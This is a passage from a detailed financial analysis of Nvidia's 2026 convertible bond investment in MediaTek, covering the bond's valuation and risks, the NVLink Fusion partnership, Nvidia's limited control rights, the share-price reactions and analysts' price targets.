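MediaTek has the opposite exposure on its debt. If the Taiwan dollar weakened from 31.6 to 35, the $3.9 billion it borrowed would cost NT$13 billion more to repay, about an eighth of its 2025 profit. But 趙 reports that MediaTek will use the money to buy materials priced in foreign currency. If its cloud customers also pay in dollars, their payments would offset much of the risk.

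These figures change if the bond is linked to the Taiwan dollar, as UMC's bonds are. WT also described its two-year convertible as "NT$ currency-linked, US$-settled".

A linked bond is in effect a Taiwan-dollar loan. Interest rates have long been lower in Taiwan than in the United States, so a lender gives up less interest by accepting a zero coupon. If the Taiwan-dollar rate were 2% and volatility 40%, a linked MediaTek bond would be worth about $4.03 billion, roughly $300 million more than an unlinked one at a US rate of 5%.

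This makes it less clear that Nvidia got better terms than UMC's investors. By the same method, UMC's 2031 bond is worth about 108% of principal, despite its higher premium and lower repayment, while MediaTek's is worth 107% without a link and 115% with one. If there is no link, the low premium on MediaTek's bond may only make up for the higher US interest that Nvidia gave up.

### Could MediaTek fail to repay?

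MediaTek borrowed roughly NT$123 billion, which equals about 14 months of profit at its 2025 level. It earned NT$105 billion that year, before it began producing custom AI chips. If it needed cash, it could cut its dividends, of which it paid NT$86 billion in 2025.

KGI expects MediaTek's cash to exceed its borrowings by NT$313 billion at the end of 2028. That forecast depends on AI chip sales that would help quadruple annual profit. Those sales would also tie up cash. KGI expects growth in parts inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus growth in what MediaTek owes suppliers, to absorb NT$363 billion in 2028, about 86% of that year's profit.

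MediaTek would be most at risk if it spent the borrowed money on parts for AI chips and its customers then cancelled their orders. Its shares would probably fall too, and Nvidia would want its money back when MediaTek was least able to repay. Nvidia's right to repayment is therefore less reliable protection than the $3.5 billion in the earlier comparison suggests.

The 5% discount rate already allows for some of this risk. If a riskless dollar loan paid 4%, the extra percentage point would reduce the repayment claim's value by $134 million. By comparison, if MediaTek had a 1% chance of defaulting each year and lenders recovered 40% of their money, the expected loss over five years would be about $100 million. MediaTek's profits and cash suggest that its risk of default is lower than 1% a year.

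### The position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, Nvidia could not yet convert, because the conversion period that 황 reports opens only around 8 December.

At the 1 September close, MediaTek's shares needed to rise another 4.6% to reach the conversion price. Even if they passed it, converting in December would not be sensible. At NT$4,640, Nvidia would give up a bond worth about $4.1 billion, on the 5% and 40% assumptions, for shares worth $3.6 billion. The bond would be worth more because it lets Nvidia wait to convert while keeping its claim to repayment. Even at NT$6,600, the bond would be worth about $100 million more than the shares.

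Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October are the first that can include the bond. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives net income of $65.3 billion but no figure for the MediaTek holding. Nvidia's Form 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, may give one.

US accounting rules treat a convertible bond as a debt security until it is converted, so this one should not appear among Nvidia's shareholdings before then. Nvidia would probably report the bond at fair value, an estimate of its market price. It generally can't carry a convertible at cost as a loan it will hold to maturity, because the right to convert gives it a reason to end the loan early.

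If Nvidia classifies the bond as "available for sale", most changes in the bond's value stay out of net income until Nvidia sells it. If Nvidia chooses the "fair value option", those changes go straight into net income. Accounting rules may also require Nvidia to treat the right to convert separately and include changes in that right's value in net income. After conversion, Nvidia would hold listed shares, and changes in their price would normally count in its net income every quarter.

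The accounting choice will barely affect Nvidia's results. The $3.5 billion investment equals about five days of Nvidia's profit in the October quarter. A 10% fall in MediaTek's shares from NT$4,315 would reduce the bond's estimated value by roughly $220 million, or 0.3% of that quarter's net income. Nvidia may therefore report the bond as part of a larger total without naming MediaTek.

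## What MediaTek agreed to do and what Nvidia does not control

On the evening MediaTek priced its bond, it announced a business agreement with Nvidia covering data centres, PCs and cars. The joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) is mostly about this agreement and has one sentence on the $3.5 billion, apart from a quotation from MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai.

Much of the agreement continues existing work. The companies will develop several more generations of RTX Spark and DGX Spark chips for PCs and small AI computers. They gave no details of MediaTek's future role, but SiliconANGLE reports that MediaTek helped design the central processors (CPUs) in the current chips and the memory controller in RTX Spark. The companies will also keep developing car platforms together. *聯發科AI大戰略結盟Nvidia打天下 盼改寫台供應鏈版圖* (吳, 2026) reports that this work dates from 2023, when MediaTek agreed to build an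 Nvidia graphics chip and Nvidia's driving software into its Dimensity Auto range.

The main change is in data centres, where MediaTek will offer NVLink Fusion to customers that want custom AI chips. This is only partly new, because MediaTek (2025) had already described itself as "one of the first adopters" of NVLink Fusion in May 2025. In August 2026, it agreed to adopt a newer version, with a type of memory that Nvidia had announced only five days earlier.

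### How NVLink Fusion works

The largest AI models don't fit on one chip, so many chips in a rack share the work and constantly exchange results. Slow connections between them leave expensive processors idle. NVLink is Nvidia's network for linking the chips in a rack. SiliconANGLE puts its speed at more than ten times that of a standard PCIe 6.0 connection, the usual link between parts of a server. NVLink Fusion uses three pieces of technology to open this network to chips that Nvidia did not design.

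The NVLink Fusion chiplet is a small piece of silicon in the same package as the customer's processor. It passes data between that processor and the NVLink network over electrical or optical connections, so the customer doesn't have to design its own network interface, and all the custom chips in a rack can work as one group.

NVLink-C2C connects the custom chip to a CPU, which runs the general software and supplies the chip with data. The CPU can be Nvidia's Rosa or another compatible model. MediaTek has worked with this link before, on the GB10 chip.

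NVHBM is Nvidia's version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The memory controller, the circuit that manages the flow of data, normally takes up space on the processor, but Nvidia moves it into the bottom layer of the memory stack. In its announcement, Nvidia claims up to 30% more bandwidth, 15% lower memory power use and up to 25% more room for computing circuits.

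Nvidia compares its custom memory with HBM4E, a standard that was itself still at the sampling stage in August, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*. In a technical article, Nvidia estimates that the power saving would make room for up to 15,000 extra 2,000-watt chips in a one-gigawatt data centre. Such a data centre could already power about 500,000 of these chips, so the gain is only 3% at most.

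The customer still designs the part of the chip that does the computing, dividing the space among arithmetic circuits, on-chip memory and control logic to suit its work. A company that ranks advertisements may want a different balance from one that trains language models. MediaTek then helps turn the design into a chip that a factory can make in volume, and adapts the memory, packaging and power use to the customer's needs.

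According to 王 (2026), in *輝達為何砸千億投資聯發科，認購海外可轉債？*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that some customers had already committed to NVLink Fusion by the time of the announcement, but neither company named them or gave a production date. Tsai said MediaTek had only just started to integrate the latest version of NVLink, so the benefits would take time.

### Did the loan buy the agreement?

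Some coverage presents the agreement as a condition of the loan. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI*, writes that Nvidia will buy the bonds and "in return" MediaTek will adopt NVLink Fusion. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek*, describes the investment as "tied to" the partnership. The joint announcement reports both the loan and the business agreement but doesn't make either a condition of the other.

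The timing also counts against a simple exchange of the loan for a promise to use Nvidia's technology. MediaTek had adopted an earlier version of NVLink Fusion 15 months before the loan and announced its financing budget a month before it. Alphabet and the other investors bought the same bond without any reported promise about Nvidia's technology.

Still, the companies probably negotiated the loan and the agreement together, since they announced them together and Nvidia took nine-tenths of the bond. Tsai also said that showing the companies were close would let customers know they could rely on both. Customers that order custom chips depend on their suppliers for years, so a loan that runs until 2031 could help MediaTek win such orders even if no contract links the loan to NVLink Fusion.

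A formal condition, if there is one, would matter most if the partnership failed. It would normally appear in the bond's terms or a separate contract. Without one, MediaTek could stop offering NVLink Fusion and keep the money until the bond matures, and Nvidia could sell its bonds and continue supplying the technology.

IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* claims that the bond and the technology licence "effectively bind MediaTek into Nvidia's ecosystem", but cites no contract term for this. Technical dependence is more plausible. Once a customer has designed a chip around Nvidia's memory and chiplet, switching to another network would mean redesigning much of the chip. MediaTek could still offer its next customer a different connection technology. SiliconANGLE describes NVLink Fusion as one of the connection technologies that MediaTek's customers can choose from.

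Nvidia is free to work with others too. Amazon plans to support NVLink Fusion starting with its Trainium4 chip, and Nvidia has announced that d-Matrix, another AI chip designer, will adopt it. Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell also came with an NVLink Fusion partnership.

### What Nvidia can control

Because Nvidia holds bonds, it cannot vote at MediaTek's shareholder meetings on directors, dividends or mergers. It could have other rights under a contract that the companies have not published. The table separates the rights Nvidia does not have from those the companies have not mentioned.

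| Possible term | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote for Nvidia | Nvidia holds bonds | Does not exist before conversion |
| Board seat for Nvidia | None reported | Very unlikely |
| MediaTek may offer only NVLink Fusion | SiliconANGLE describes a choice of technologies | Very unlikely |
| Nvidia may work only with MediaTek | Amazon, Marvell and d-Matrix are also partners | Does not exist |
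| Minimum orders or purchases | None reported | Not disclosed |
| Licence fees for NVLink Fusion | Nvidia expects to charge for a licence | Terms not disclosed |
| Nvidia veto over MediaTek's decisions | None reported | Not disclosed |

The lack of any report is better evidence for some rows than for others. A board seat would be hard to hide, because MediaTek's shareholders elect its directors and the company publishes their names. Suppliers routinely keep volumes and prices secret, so minimum orders could easily exist without being reported. The licence fees may not be settled yet. Dion Harris, an Nvidia director responsible for AI infrastructure, said it was reasonable to expect a licensing arrangement, but that details would come later.

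In a disclaimer at the end of the joint announcement, MediaTek "makes no representation, warranty, or assurance" that the collaboration will achieve its goals. Such wording is standard and would not cancel a binding contract. But it means investors can't treat the announcement as a sales forecast, or Huang's remark that the partnership will last ten years as a contract term.

Nvidia does have some power as a lender. Bondholders can usually vote on changes to the terms, such as a later repayment date, and a large majority can normally bind the rest. Nvidia holds nine-tenths of the bonds, so it could probably decide such votes alone. If MediaTek broke the terms, Nvidia could probably also demand early repayment without the support of other holders. These powers protect the loan but don't let Nvidia choose MediaTek's products or customers.

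Converting all its bonds would give Nvidia about 1.5% of MediaTek's votes. That is far too little to block a merger, which in Taiwan generally takes more than a third of the votes at a shareholder meeting. But Taiwanese company law lets shareholders with at least 1% propose an item for the annual meeting and nominate candidates for the board. Nvidia would reach 1% by converting about two-thirds of its bonds, though its candidate would still need other shareholders' support to win.

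### Did regulators have to approve the deal?

The companies did not mention any regulatory approval in their announcement. Taiwan requires a company to register an overseas bond with the Financial Supervisory Commission, its financial regulator, before selling it. As the borrower, MediaTek is responsible for this registration, which is different from a review of whether Nvidia is a suitable investor.

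Nvidia would face few obstacles in Taiwan if it converted the bonds into shares. It would need to register as a foreign investor and appoint a local custodian. Taiwan generally requires government approval when a foreign investor buys 10% or more of a listed company in a single transaction, and it reviews a share purchase as a merger if the buyer would hold at least one-third of the votes. Nvidia's 1.5% would be well below both levels, and also below the 5% at which a shareholder must publicly report its stake.

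The United States could be more of an obstacle, even though the stake is small. US antitrust law requires buyers to notify the authorities before some large purchases of voting shares, including shares in foreign companies with substantial US sales. The test depends partly on their value, and $3.5 billion is far above the minimum. Convertible bonds don't count as voting shares until the holder converts them, so the rule would apply at conversion rather than at purchase.

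Passive investors that hold up to 10% of a company are exempt from filing a notice with the authorities. Nvidia might not qualify, because it competes with MediaTek in AI chips and works closely with it. If no exemption applied, Nvidia would have to file and normally wait 30 days before converting. The authorities could use that time to examine whether the stake harms competition.

### Why Nvidia would help customers replace its chips

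NVLink Fusion makes it easier for customers to replace Nvidia's GPUs with custom chips. Nvidia offers it because it expects many of them to do so anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as developers of their own AI chips and describes NVLink Fusion as Nvidia's hedge against that trend.

Huang made the same point in an interview with Bloomberg, saying that custom chips were already in the market and that each project MediaTek won would give Nvidia a chance to sell something. An AI data centre also needs CPUs, switches and other network equipment, all of which Nvidia makes. Peddie quotes Nvidia as saying, "We think of ourselves as an infrastructure provider, not a chip builder."

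To see when this works, suppose Nvidia has ten customers of equal size. It earns $100 million from each one that buys a full GPU system, $25 million from each one that uses its own chips with Nvidia's connections, and nothing from those that leave. Suppose also that four of the ten would leave without NVLink Fusion.

| Situation | GPU customers | Custom-chip customers using Nvidia's connections | Nvidia's revenue |
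|---|---|---|---|
| No NVLink Fusion | 6 | 0 | $600 million |
| NVLink Fusion keeps the four who would have left | 6 | 4 | $700 million |
| It also persuades one GPU customer to switch | 5 | 5 | $625 million |
| It persuades two GPU customers to switch | 4 | 6 | $550 million |

In this example, Nvidia gains if NVLink Fusion mostly attracts customers that were leaving anyway, and loses if it leads two others to give up GPUs. Harris denied that opening the platform would create competition for Nvidia's GPUs, saying that different kinds of work need different chips. That is true of some work, but a cloud company with a fixed budget may still buy fewer GPUs when its own chips become easier to use.

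Patrizio points out that customers also can't use NVLink Fusion to connect to processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. A company that designs its own chip to depend less on Nvidia could still need Nvidia's network for every rack it adds. Other ways to connect AI chips include UALink, an open standard, and Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet. But IEEE ComSoc considers NVLink the only mature option for sharing memory closely between chips in a rack, which would make leaving it difficult.

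### Serving both Google and Nvidia

NVLink Fusion does little to resolve the conflict over MediaTek's most important AI customer. Google's TPU, thought to be MediaTek's first custom AI chip, was due to enter production in the fourth quarter of 2026, too soon to use a version of NVLink that MediaTek had only begun to integrate in August. Google also has its own network for connecting TPUs, so it needs Nvidia's less. If Google uses more TPUs in place of GPUs, Nvidia may sell little or nothing alongside them.

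Nvidia's loan may help Google do this, since KGI links MediaTek's use of the money to TPU production. Nvidia would get some of the benefit through its right to convert the loan into shares, because a successful TPU business should raise MediaTek's share price. But the hedge is small, since at KGI's target price of NT$6,600 Nvidia would gain about $1.6 billion, a little over two days of its profit in the October quarter.

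MediaTek's public comments on the two relationships are friendly and general. When it announced the bond, it called Alphabet a long-term AI infrastructure partner, according to 王. In the joint interview with Huang, Tsai said demand for AI was varied and MediaTek would keep investing in custom chips, its own connection technology and advanced packaging, according to 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳、蔡力行同台受訪秀兄弟情！相識25年 砸1107億合作「十年藍圖」* (2026). Those plans are consistent with wanting to serve customers whether or not they use Nvidia's network.

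The comments leave open how MediaTek would protect confidential information. Its engineers may learn details of both Google's chips and Nvidia's future products, so each company would want limits on who sees what. Chip designers that serve competing customers usually handle this with separate teams and confidentiality agreements. Owning bonds would not normally entitle Nvidia to see Google's designs.

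Tsai said supplies of high-bandwidth memory and substrates were under pressure. If MediaTek can't get enough for all its customers, it will have to choose between the TPU and chips for NVLink Fusion customers. The companies have not reported any term that would give Nvidia's partners priority, but such terms in supply contracts are often private.

The choice will become more pressing as MediaTek wins more customers. By November it had added a second customer from outside China, according to an analyst cited in 三立新聞網's *聯發科Q4怎麼看* (2026). A second large customer would make MediaTek less dependent on Google. If that customer chose NVLink Fusion, Nvidia would also have a direct commercial interest in how MediaTek divides its supplies.

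## How share prices moved in Taipei and New York

Investors in Taipei first traded on the news on the morning of 1 September. MediaTek's shares opened at NT$4,315, up 9.9% from NT$3,925, and stayed at that price, the highest permitted that day, until the close. The Taiwan Stock Exchange's daily price limit prevents a share from rising or falling by more than 10% in one day. A 10% rise would have taken MediaTek to NT$4,317.50, but shares this expensive trade in steps of NT$5.

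林 reports that buyers were soon queuing for more than 10,000 lots of 1,000 shares each. *快訊／聯發科「富爸爸」輝達千億加持 漲停委買逾2.6萬張* (高, 2026) puts the queue at 26,903 lots 20 minutes after the open. That is 26.9 million shares, or about four days of trading at KGI's three-month average of 6.57 million a day. At NT$4,315 a share, the orders were worth NT$116 billion, slightly more than Nvidia lent.

The queue of buy orders probably overstates how many shares investors wanted. Investors who expect an order to be only partly filled have a reason to order more than they want, and they can cancel the unfilled part. Still, a queue this long means that few owners were willing to sell at NT$4,315.

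There is little sign that the news leaked. MediaTek's shares fell 1.51% on 31 August, more than the 0.44% fall in the Taiex, the exchange's main index, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex recoups part of losses before MSCI adjustments take effect* (2026). MediaTek set the bond's conversion price from that day's close, so a leak would probably have raised both the close and Nvidia's conversion price.

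### What the price limit hid

Suppose investors decided overnight that a MediaTek share was worth NT$4,700, about 20% more than before. The daily price limit would stop them from bidding more than NT$4,315 on the first day. Owners who agreed with the new valuation would refuse to sell, so few shares would change hands and buy orders would queue. The next day's limit would be NT$4,745, so the price could then reach NT$4,700. The first day's gain would be 9.9% whether investors thought the shares were worth 10%, 20% or 30% more.

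MediaTek ended the week at about NT$4,415, up 12.5% since the announcement but only 2.3% above the first day's limit. That was well below what the rule by then allowed, so the limit was no longer holding the price down. Most of the gain had come on the first day, and the limit had held back only a small part of it.

The market was falling during those days, which may have hidden some of the response to the investment. The Taiex lost 1.67% on 2 September after a US strike on Iran pushed up oil prices, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex plunges as crude oil prices spike amid Middle East concerns* (2026).

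The table shows both prices through September. All changes are measured from the 31 August close, and the 4 September price is calculated from the next trading day's gain.

| Close | MediaTek | Change | Taiex change | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | NT$4,315 | +9.9% | +1.8% | First trading after the announcement |
| 4 September | about NT$4,415 | +12.5% | +0.9% | End of the first week |
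| 7 September | NT$4,760 | +21.3% | +2.6% | Rally in chip shares |
| 8 September | NT$4,710 | +20.0% | +2.1% | MediaTek issues the bonds |
| 9 September | NT$4,625 | +17.8% | +2.3% | Investors take profits |
| 21 September | NT$5,010 | +27.6% | +3.4% | Record share price |

### Later gains had other causes

MediaTek rose 7.81% on 7 September, passing the conversion price of NT$4,513.75, but the rise may not have been a response to Nvidia's investment. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex closes at 2nd-highest level led by semiconductor stocks* (2026) attributes it to MediaTek's custom chip business. US chip shares had also risen 3.38% the previous Friday, and the chipmaker UMC rose by the 10% daily limit on 7 September after reporting strong August sales.

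MediaTek's shares slipped 1.05% on 8 September, the day it issued the bonds. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares drift lower amid lack of direction* (2026) describes the fall as profit-taking. Investors had known the issue date for a week, so they had no reason to react strongly. At NT$4,710, the shares Nvidia could eventually receive were worth about $3.65 billion, more than the $3.5 billion it was lending, because the share price had already risen past the 15% premium Nvidia accepted on 31 August.

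MediaTek's shares fell another 1.80% on 9 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares edge up as TSMC falls from intraday high* (2026). The next day the company reported August revenue of NT$64.2 billion, a monthly record and 44% more than a year earlier (高, *聯發科8月營收641.83億元 月增32%、年增44%創下新高*, 2026). Investors then had new evidence about MediaTek's existing business, so it is hard to tell from later share prices how they viewed the bond.

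三立新聞網's *收盤／台股大漲538點！「發哥」狂飆天價站上5000大關 爆470億成交巨量* calls MediaTek's NT$5,010 close on 21 September a record. The whole market was strong at the time. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex closes slightly higher after surging to record intraday high* (2026) reports that the index rose nearly 900 points during the next day's trading before losing most of the gain.

By 8 October MediaTek was back at NT$4,690, according to Google Finance, which lists a 52-week high of NT$5,480. The shares must have reached that high after the 21 September record, so they lost NT$790 in less than three weeks, about twice the NT$390 they gained on the first day of the deal. MediaTek's third-quarter results and its November talks about a bank loan came later, so a December share price would reflect the response to both as well as to the deal.

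MediaTek's shares had also made large moves before the deal. They hit the daily limit on 25 May, closing at NT$4,245, according to *AI Stocks Drive TAIEX to Record High of 43,644 Points* (2026). They rose 5.62% on 26 August, when investors were hoping for good results from Nvidia, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end sharply higher ahead of Nvidia's results* (2026). But on 2 June they slipped 0.66% to NT$4,575, even though Nvidia had just presented a PC chip developed with MediaTek, according to Focus Taiwan. The first-day price of NT$4,315 was 5.7% below that 2 June price from three months earlier.

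### How much of the first day's gain came from the market

The Taiex rose 1.78% on 1 September, to its highest close in two months, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex soars to 2-month closing high on Nvidia-MediaTek deal* (2026). MediaTek's gain was about 8.2 percentage points larger. This gap understates how much MediaTek outperformed the rest of the market, because MediaTek itself accounted for about 190 of the 820 points the index gained.

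Those 190 points were 0.41% of the previous day's index. A 9.9% gain in MediaTek's shares produced them, which means that MediaTek made up about 4.1% of the index. The rest of the market therefore rose by

(1.78% − 0.41%) ÷ (1 − 0.041) ≈ 1.4%

MediaTek's shares rose about 8.5 percentage points more than the other shares. If MediaTek's shares normally move one and a half times as much as the market, the part of the gain not due to the market falls to about 7.8 points.

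Subtracting the market's whole rise may understate the response to the deal, because the deal may have caused some of that rise. Kevin Su, an analyst at Hua Nan Securities, told Focus Taiwan that the deal led investors to shrug off the previous night's losses in the United States. The buying was broad. 黃 (2026), in *台股「九月開門紅」漲820點逼近47K！聯發科、緯穎雙漲停 三大法人掃貨561億*, reports that the three main groups of institutional investors bought a net NT$56.1 billion of Taiwanese shares that day. The server maker Wiwynn, which received no loan from Nvidia, also closed at its limit.

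### A $20 billion gain after a $3.5 billion loan

With 1,605 million shares, the first-day gain raised MediaTek's market value by

NT$390 × 1,605 million ≈ NT$626 billion

That is $19.7 billion, or 5.6 times what Nvidia invested, at KGI's exchange rate of about NT$31.7 to the dollar. Without the 1.4% rise in the rest of the market, the figure would have been about $16.9 billion.

The loan can't explain this, because it added about as much to MediaTek's debt as to its cash. Assuming 5% interest and 40% volatility, as before, the whole bond was worth about $260 million more than MediaTek received for it, so the financing alone should have slightly reduced the value of the shares.

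Investors must have been responding mainly to something else. They may have expected new customers from NVLink Fusion, or taken Nvidia's willingness to lend as a sign that MediaTek's AI business was sound. The loan also made MediaTek less likely to run short of parts. Because the companies announced the loan and the business agreement together, the share price can't show how much each contributed.

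The gain required only a modest rise in expected profit. KGI's price target values MediaTek at 25 times annual profit. At that multiple, the NT$626 billion gain in market value corresponds to about NT$25 billion of extra profit a year, or about 6% of the NT$421 billion KGI was already forecasting for 2028. Neither company has published a sales forecast for the agreement, so it is unclear whether it will bring in that much.

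The $20 billion rise in MediaTek's market value on 1 September was a gain for people who already owned its shares. Market value is the latest price multiplied by all the shares, including the great majority that nobody traded that day, so investors did not need to put in $20 billion to produce the rise. MediaTek received none of the gain in cash. The estimated value of Nvidia's $3.5 billion bond investment rose by about $200 million.

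### Suppliers, rivals and funds

Shares in MediaTek's suppliers gave mixed evidence that investors expected it to spend the money on supplies. ASE, which packages and tests chips, gained 4.45%, but TSMC rose only 1.46%, about the same as the rest of the market.

KGI expects much of the money to go to substrates, but other factors affected the share prices of both large substrate makers in that day's news. Kinsus rose more than 6% after briefly touching its daily limit, but it had fallen heavily the day before, according to 卡優新聞網's *今日台股》輝達助攻！聯發科股價強攻漲停 台股漲820點、收今日最高點46948點* (2026). Unimicron fell 2.80%, after losing 10% on Monday, because prosecutors were investigating whether it had relabelled Chinese products as Taiwanese. The memory makers Nanya and Winbond also fell, by more than 4% and 3% respectively, although MediaTek needs memory for its data-centre customers.

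Companies closer to MediaTek's own business did better. *焦點股》達發：富爸爸聯發科帶飛 開盤衝漲停* (卓, 2026) reports that MediaTek's affiliate Airoha rose by the daily limit at the open. Alchip, a Taiwanese company that competes with MediaTek in custom chip design, rose 4.91%. Investors seem to have taken the deal as good news for custom chips in general. If they had expected MediaTek to take Alchip's customers, Alchip's shares should have lagged the market.

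Many Taiwanese savers own MediaTek through exchange-traded funds. 三立新聞網's *輝達重金結盟聯發科！「10檔」跟著發哥一起發* reports that more than 60 of these funds benefited from the rise, and eight of the ten with the heaviest MediaTek holdings beat the market with dividends included.

MediaTek's first-day rise had a small direct effect on funds that held it. It added about 1% to a fund with 10% of its money in MediaTek and 0.4% to one that held MediaTek in the same proportion as the index. Any larger difference between two such funds must have come from their other shares or from other days.

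### What happened in New York

New York trading on 31 August began at 21:30 Taipei time, so US investors could respond before the Taipei market reopened. Most of the main US indexes fell that day. 卡優新聞網 attributes this to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, which raised oil prices and made investors expect higher interest rates. But the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which includes Nvidia, Broadcom and Marvell, rose 0.5%.

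One market-data aggregator shows Nvidia falling about 4.6% on 31 August, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the index. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, the other companies would have had to gain about 1.1% on average for the index to rise as it did. That is possible, but such a large fall in the leading AI chip company while other chipmakers rose would have been major news, and Focus Taiwan's account of the US losses mentions only oil and the Middle East.

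The aggregator may have used the wrong date or measured the change over several days. On Friday 28 August, the same chip index fell 3.47% after Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh signalled a tough line on inflation. A 4.6% fall in Nvidia would fit that session, which came before the deal, much better. Nvidia had also published its quarterly results two days earlier, which gave investors another reason to trade its shares.

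The 4.6% fall in Nvidia's shares first needs confirmation from an exchange record or an established news outlet. Even if the figure and date are correct, the deal is unlikely to have caused the fall. Nvidia is worth several trillion dollars, and a 4.6% fall is a loss of $46 billion for every trillion, while losing the entire loan would have cost it $3.5 billion. Investors could have sold because the deal added to wider worries about circular financing, which Reuters raised in its report that day, but attributing a fall this large to those worries would require evidence.

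The share prices of Broadcom and Marvell are a better test of how US investors saw the deal, because both companies compete with MediaTek for custom chip orders. If investors expected MediaTek to take business from the two companies, their shares should have done worse than the chip index on 31 August and 1 September. The index rose 0.5% on 31 August, which rules out a general sell-off in chip shares that day, but either company's shares could still have fallen. A move in Marvell's shares would be harder to interpret, because Nvidia had already invested in Marvell and formed an NVLink Fusion partnership with it.

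### Why WT Microelectronics' shares fell

A company's shares do not usually rise to their upper limit when it issues a convertible bond. Shares of WT Microelectronics, the Taiwanese chip distributor, fell about 8% when it priced one in November 2025.

One likely reason is that WT sold depositary receipts at the same time, which made some dilution certain. MediaTek's shareholders face dilution only if the lenders convert.

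The type of buyer may also matter. Hedge funds often buy convertible bonds and sell borrowed shares of the issuer to limit their losses if the share price falls. These sales push the price down when the bonds are issued. If hedge funds had bought MediaTek's whole issue and sold half the shares they could convert into, they would have sold about 13.7 million shares, or two days of normal trading. But Nvidia bought nine-tenths of the bonds and has a business reason to hold them. If all the other buyers hedged the same way, they would sell only about 1.4 million shares, a fifth of a day's trading.

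WT's lenders also brought it no new business. MediaTek announced both a bond and an expanded partnership with the leading AI chip company, and the good news about the partnership probably outweighed any concern about dilution. The two cases differ in too many ways to infer from WT's 8% fall how MediaTek's shares would have moved if investment funds had bought the bonds.

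## What analysts concluded

On 1 September KGI published a note on the deal under a title that means "win-win cooperation". KGI kept its advice to add to holdings of MediaTek and its twelve-month price target of NT$6,600, which was 53% above that day's close of NT$4,315.

KGI expected Google's TPU business to grow so fast that Nvidia could earn a high return even if the bond were purely a financial investment. MediaTek would get money for substrates, a closer partnership in PCs and a wider range of AI projects. KGI thought the bond and the start of mass production could lead investors to value the shares more highly, but it did not raise its price target.

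### How KGI built its target

The target multiplies a forecast of earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) by the price KGI thinks investors will pay for each dollar of yearly profit:

NT$264.49 × 25 ≈ NT$6,600

KGI expects MediaTek's earnings per share to rise from NT$66.16 in 2025 to about four times that in 2028. It describes 25 times earnings as a cyclical-peak multiple, so its target depends on both very fast growth and a high valuation. Applying the same multiple to KGI's 2027 forecast of NT$123.26 gives about NT$3,080 a share, more than a fifth below the price before the deal.

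Google accounts for most of the growth. KGI forecasts TPU revenue of $2.4 billion in 2026 and $15.6 billion in 2027, or 11% and 40% of MediaTek's sales. It expects MediaTek to supply half of Google's TPUs in 2028 and 2029, after the next version, v9, enters mass production. On that basis, it forecasts custom AI chip revenue of $50 billion in 2028, or 67% of sales, if supplies are sufficient and yields (the share of chips that work) are not a problem.

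The next table shows how the target changes if those sales fall short. It assumes that custom AI chips earn the same profit per dollar of sales as MediaTek's other products, which is only roughly true. The last column uses a multiple of 20, as in Goldman Sachs' February 2026 note, *Stronger AI ASIC ramp to drive the next leg of earnings growth*.

| Custom AI chip revenue in 2028 | Earnings per share | Share value at 25 times | Share value at 20 times |
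|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, KGI's forecast | NT$264 | NT$6,610 | NT$5,290 |
| $44 billion, the August consensus | NT$244 | NT$6,100 | NT$4,880 |
| $25 billion, half of KGI's forecast | NT$176 | NT$4,400 | NT$3,520 |
| None | NT$87 | NT$2,180 | NT$1,750 |

About two-thirds of KGI's target, or NT$4,420 a share, depends on custom AI chips. If MediaTek sold half as many as KGI expects, the shares would be worth slightly less than Nvidia's conversion price even at the higher multiple.

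### Forecasts and guidance

KGI's forecast for 2027 was not unusually optimistic. On 26 August, five days before the deal, Ansari reported consensus forecasts of NT$535 billion in custom AI chip revenue for 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion for 2028. The figures came from Visible Alpha, which combines brokers' forecasts. The table converts them at NT$31.7 to the dollar.

| Year | MediaTek, July | MediaTek, October | Consensus, August | KGI, September |
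|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | More than $2 billion | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2027 | $12 billion to $16 billion | About $16 billion | $16.9 billion | $15.6 billion |
| 2028 | — | — | $44.2 billion | $50 billion |

KGI's figures for 2026 and 2027 cover only the TPU, while the others cover all custom AI chips. This makes little difference, because MediaTek expects no revenue from a second customer before 2028.

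Before the deal, MediaTek had already raised its target share of the 2027 market from 10–15% to 15–20%. In October, chief executive Rick Tsai moved the target to the top of that range. EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026) reports that he attributed the whole $16 billion to the first chip programme. The new guidance therefore gives no sign that NVLink Fusion will add sales in 2027, and it is still slightly below what brokers expected before Nvidia invested.

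For 2028, investors have only the brokers' earnings forecasts, which differ widely. 三立新聞網's *外資估聯發科挑戰1萬元？* (2026) gives estimates of about NT$300 a share from Morgan Stanley and NT$427 from Goldman Sachs. Goldman's figure is NT$163 above KGI's, and this gap reflects disagreement about MediaTek's existing plans. At KGI's multiple, the first-day rise in MediaTek's shares implies that investors expected the deal to add about NT$16 to earnings per share, about a tenth of that gap.

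### A target older than the deal

KGI set its NT$6,600 target for MediaTek's shares a month before Nvidia's deal, so the target is not a forecast of the investment's effect. KGI's record of its past targets dates it to 31 July, when the shares closed at NT$3,555.

KGI's forecasts do not appear to include the bond either. Its projected balance sheet for the end of 2026 has about NT$27 billion of borrowing, while the bond alone raised roughly NT$123 billion. If KGI counted the new shares from full conversion, its method would give a target of about NT$6,500.

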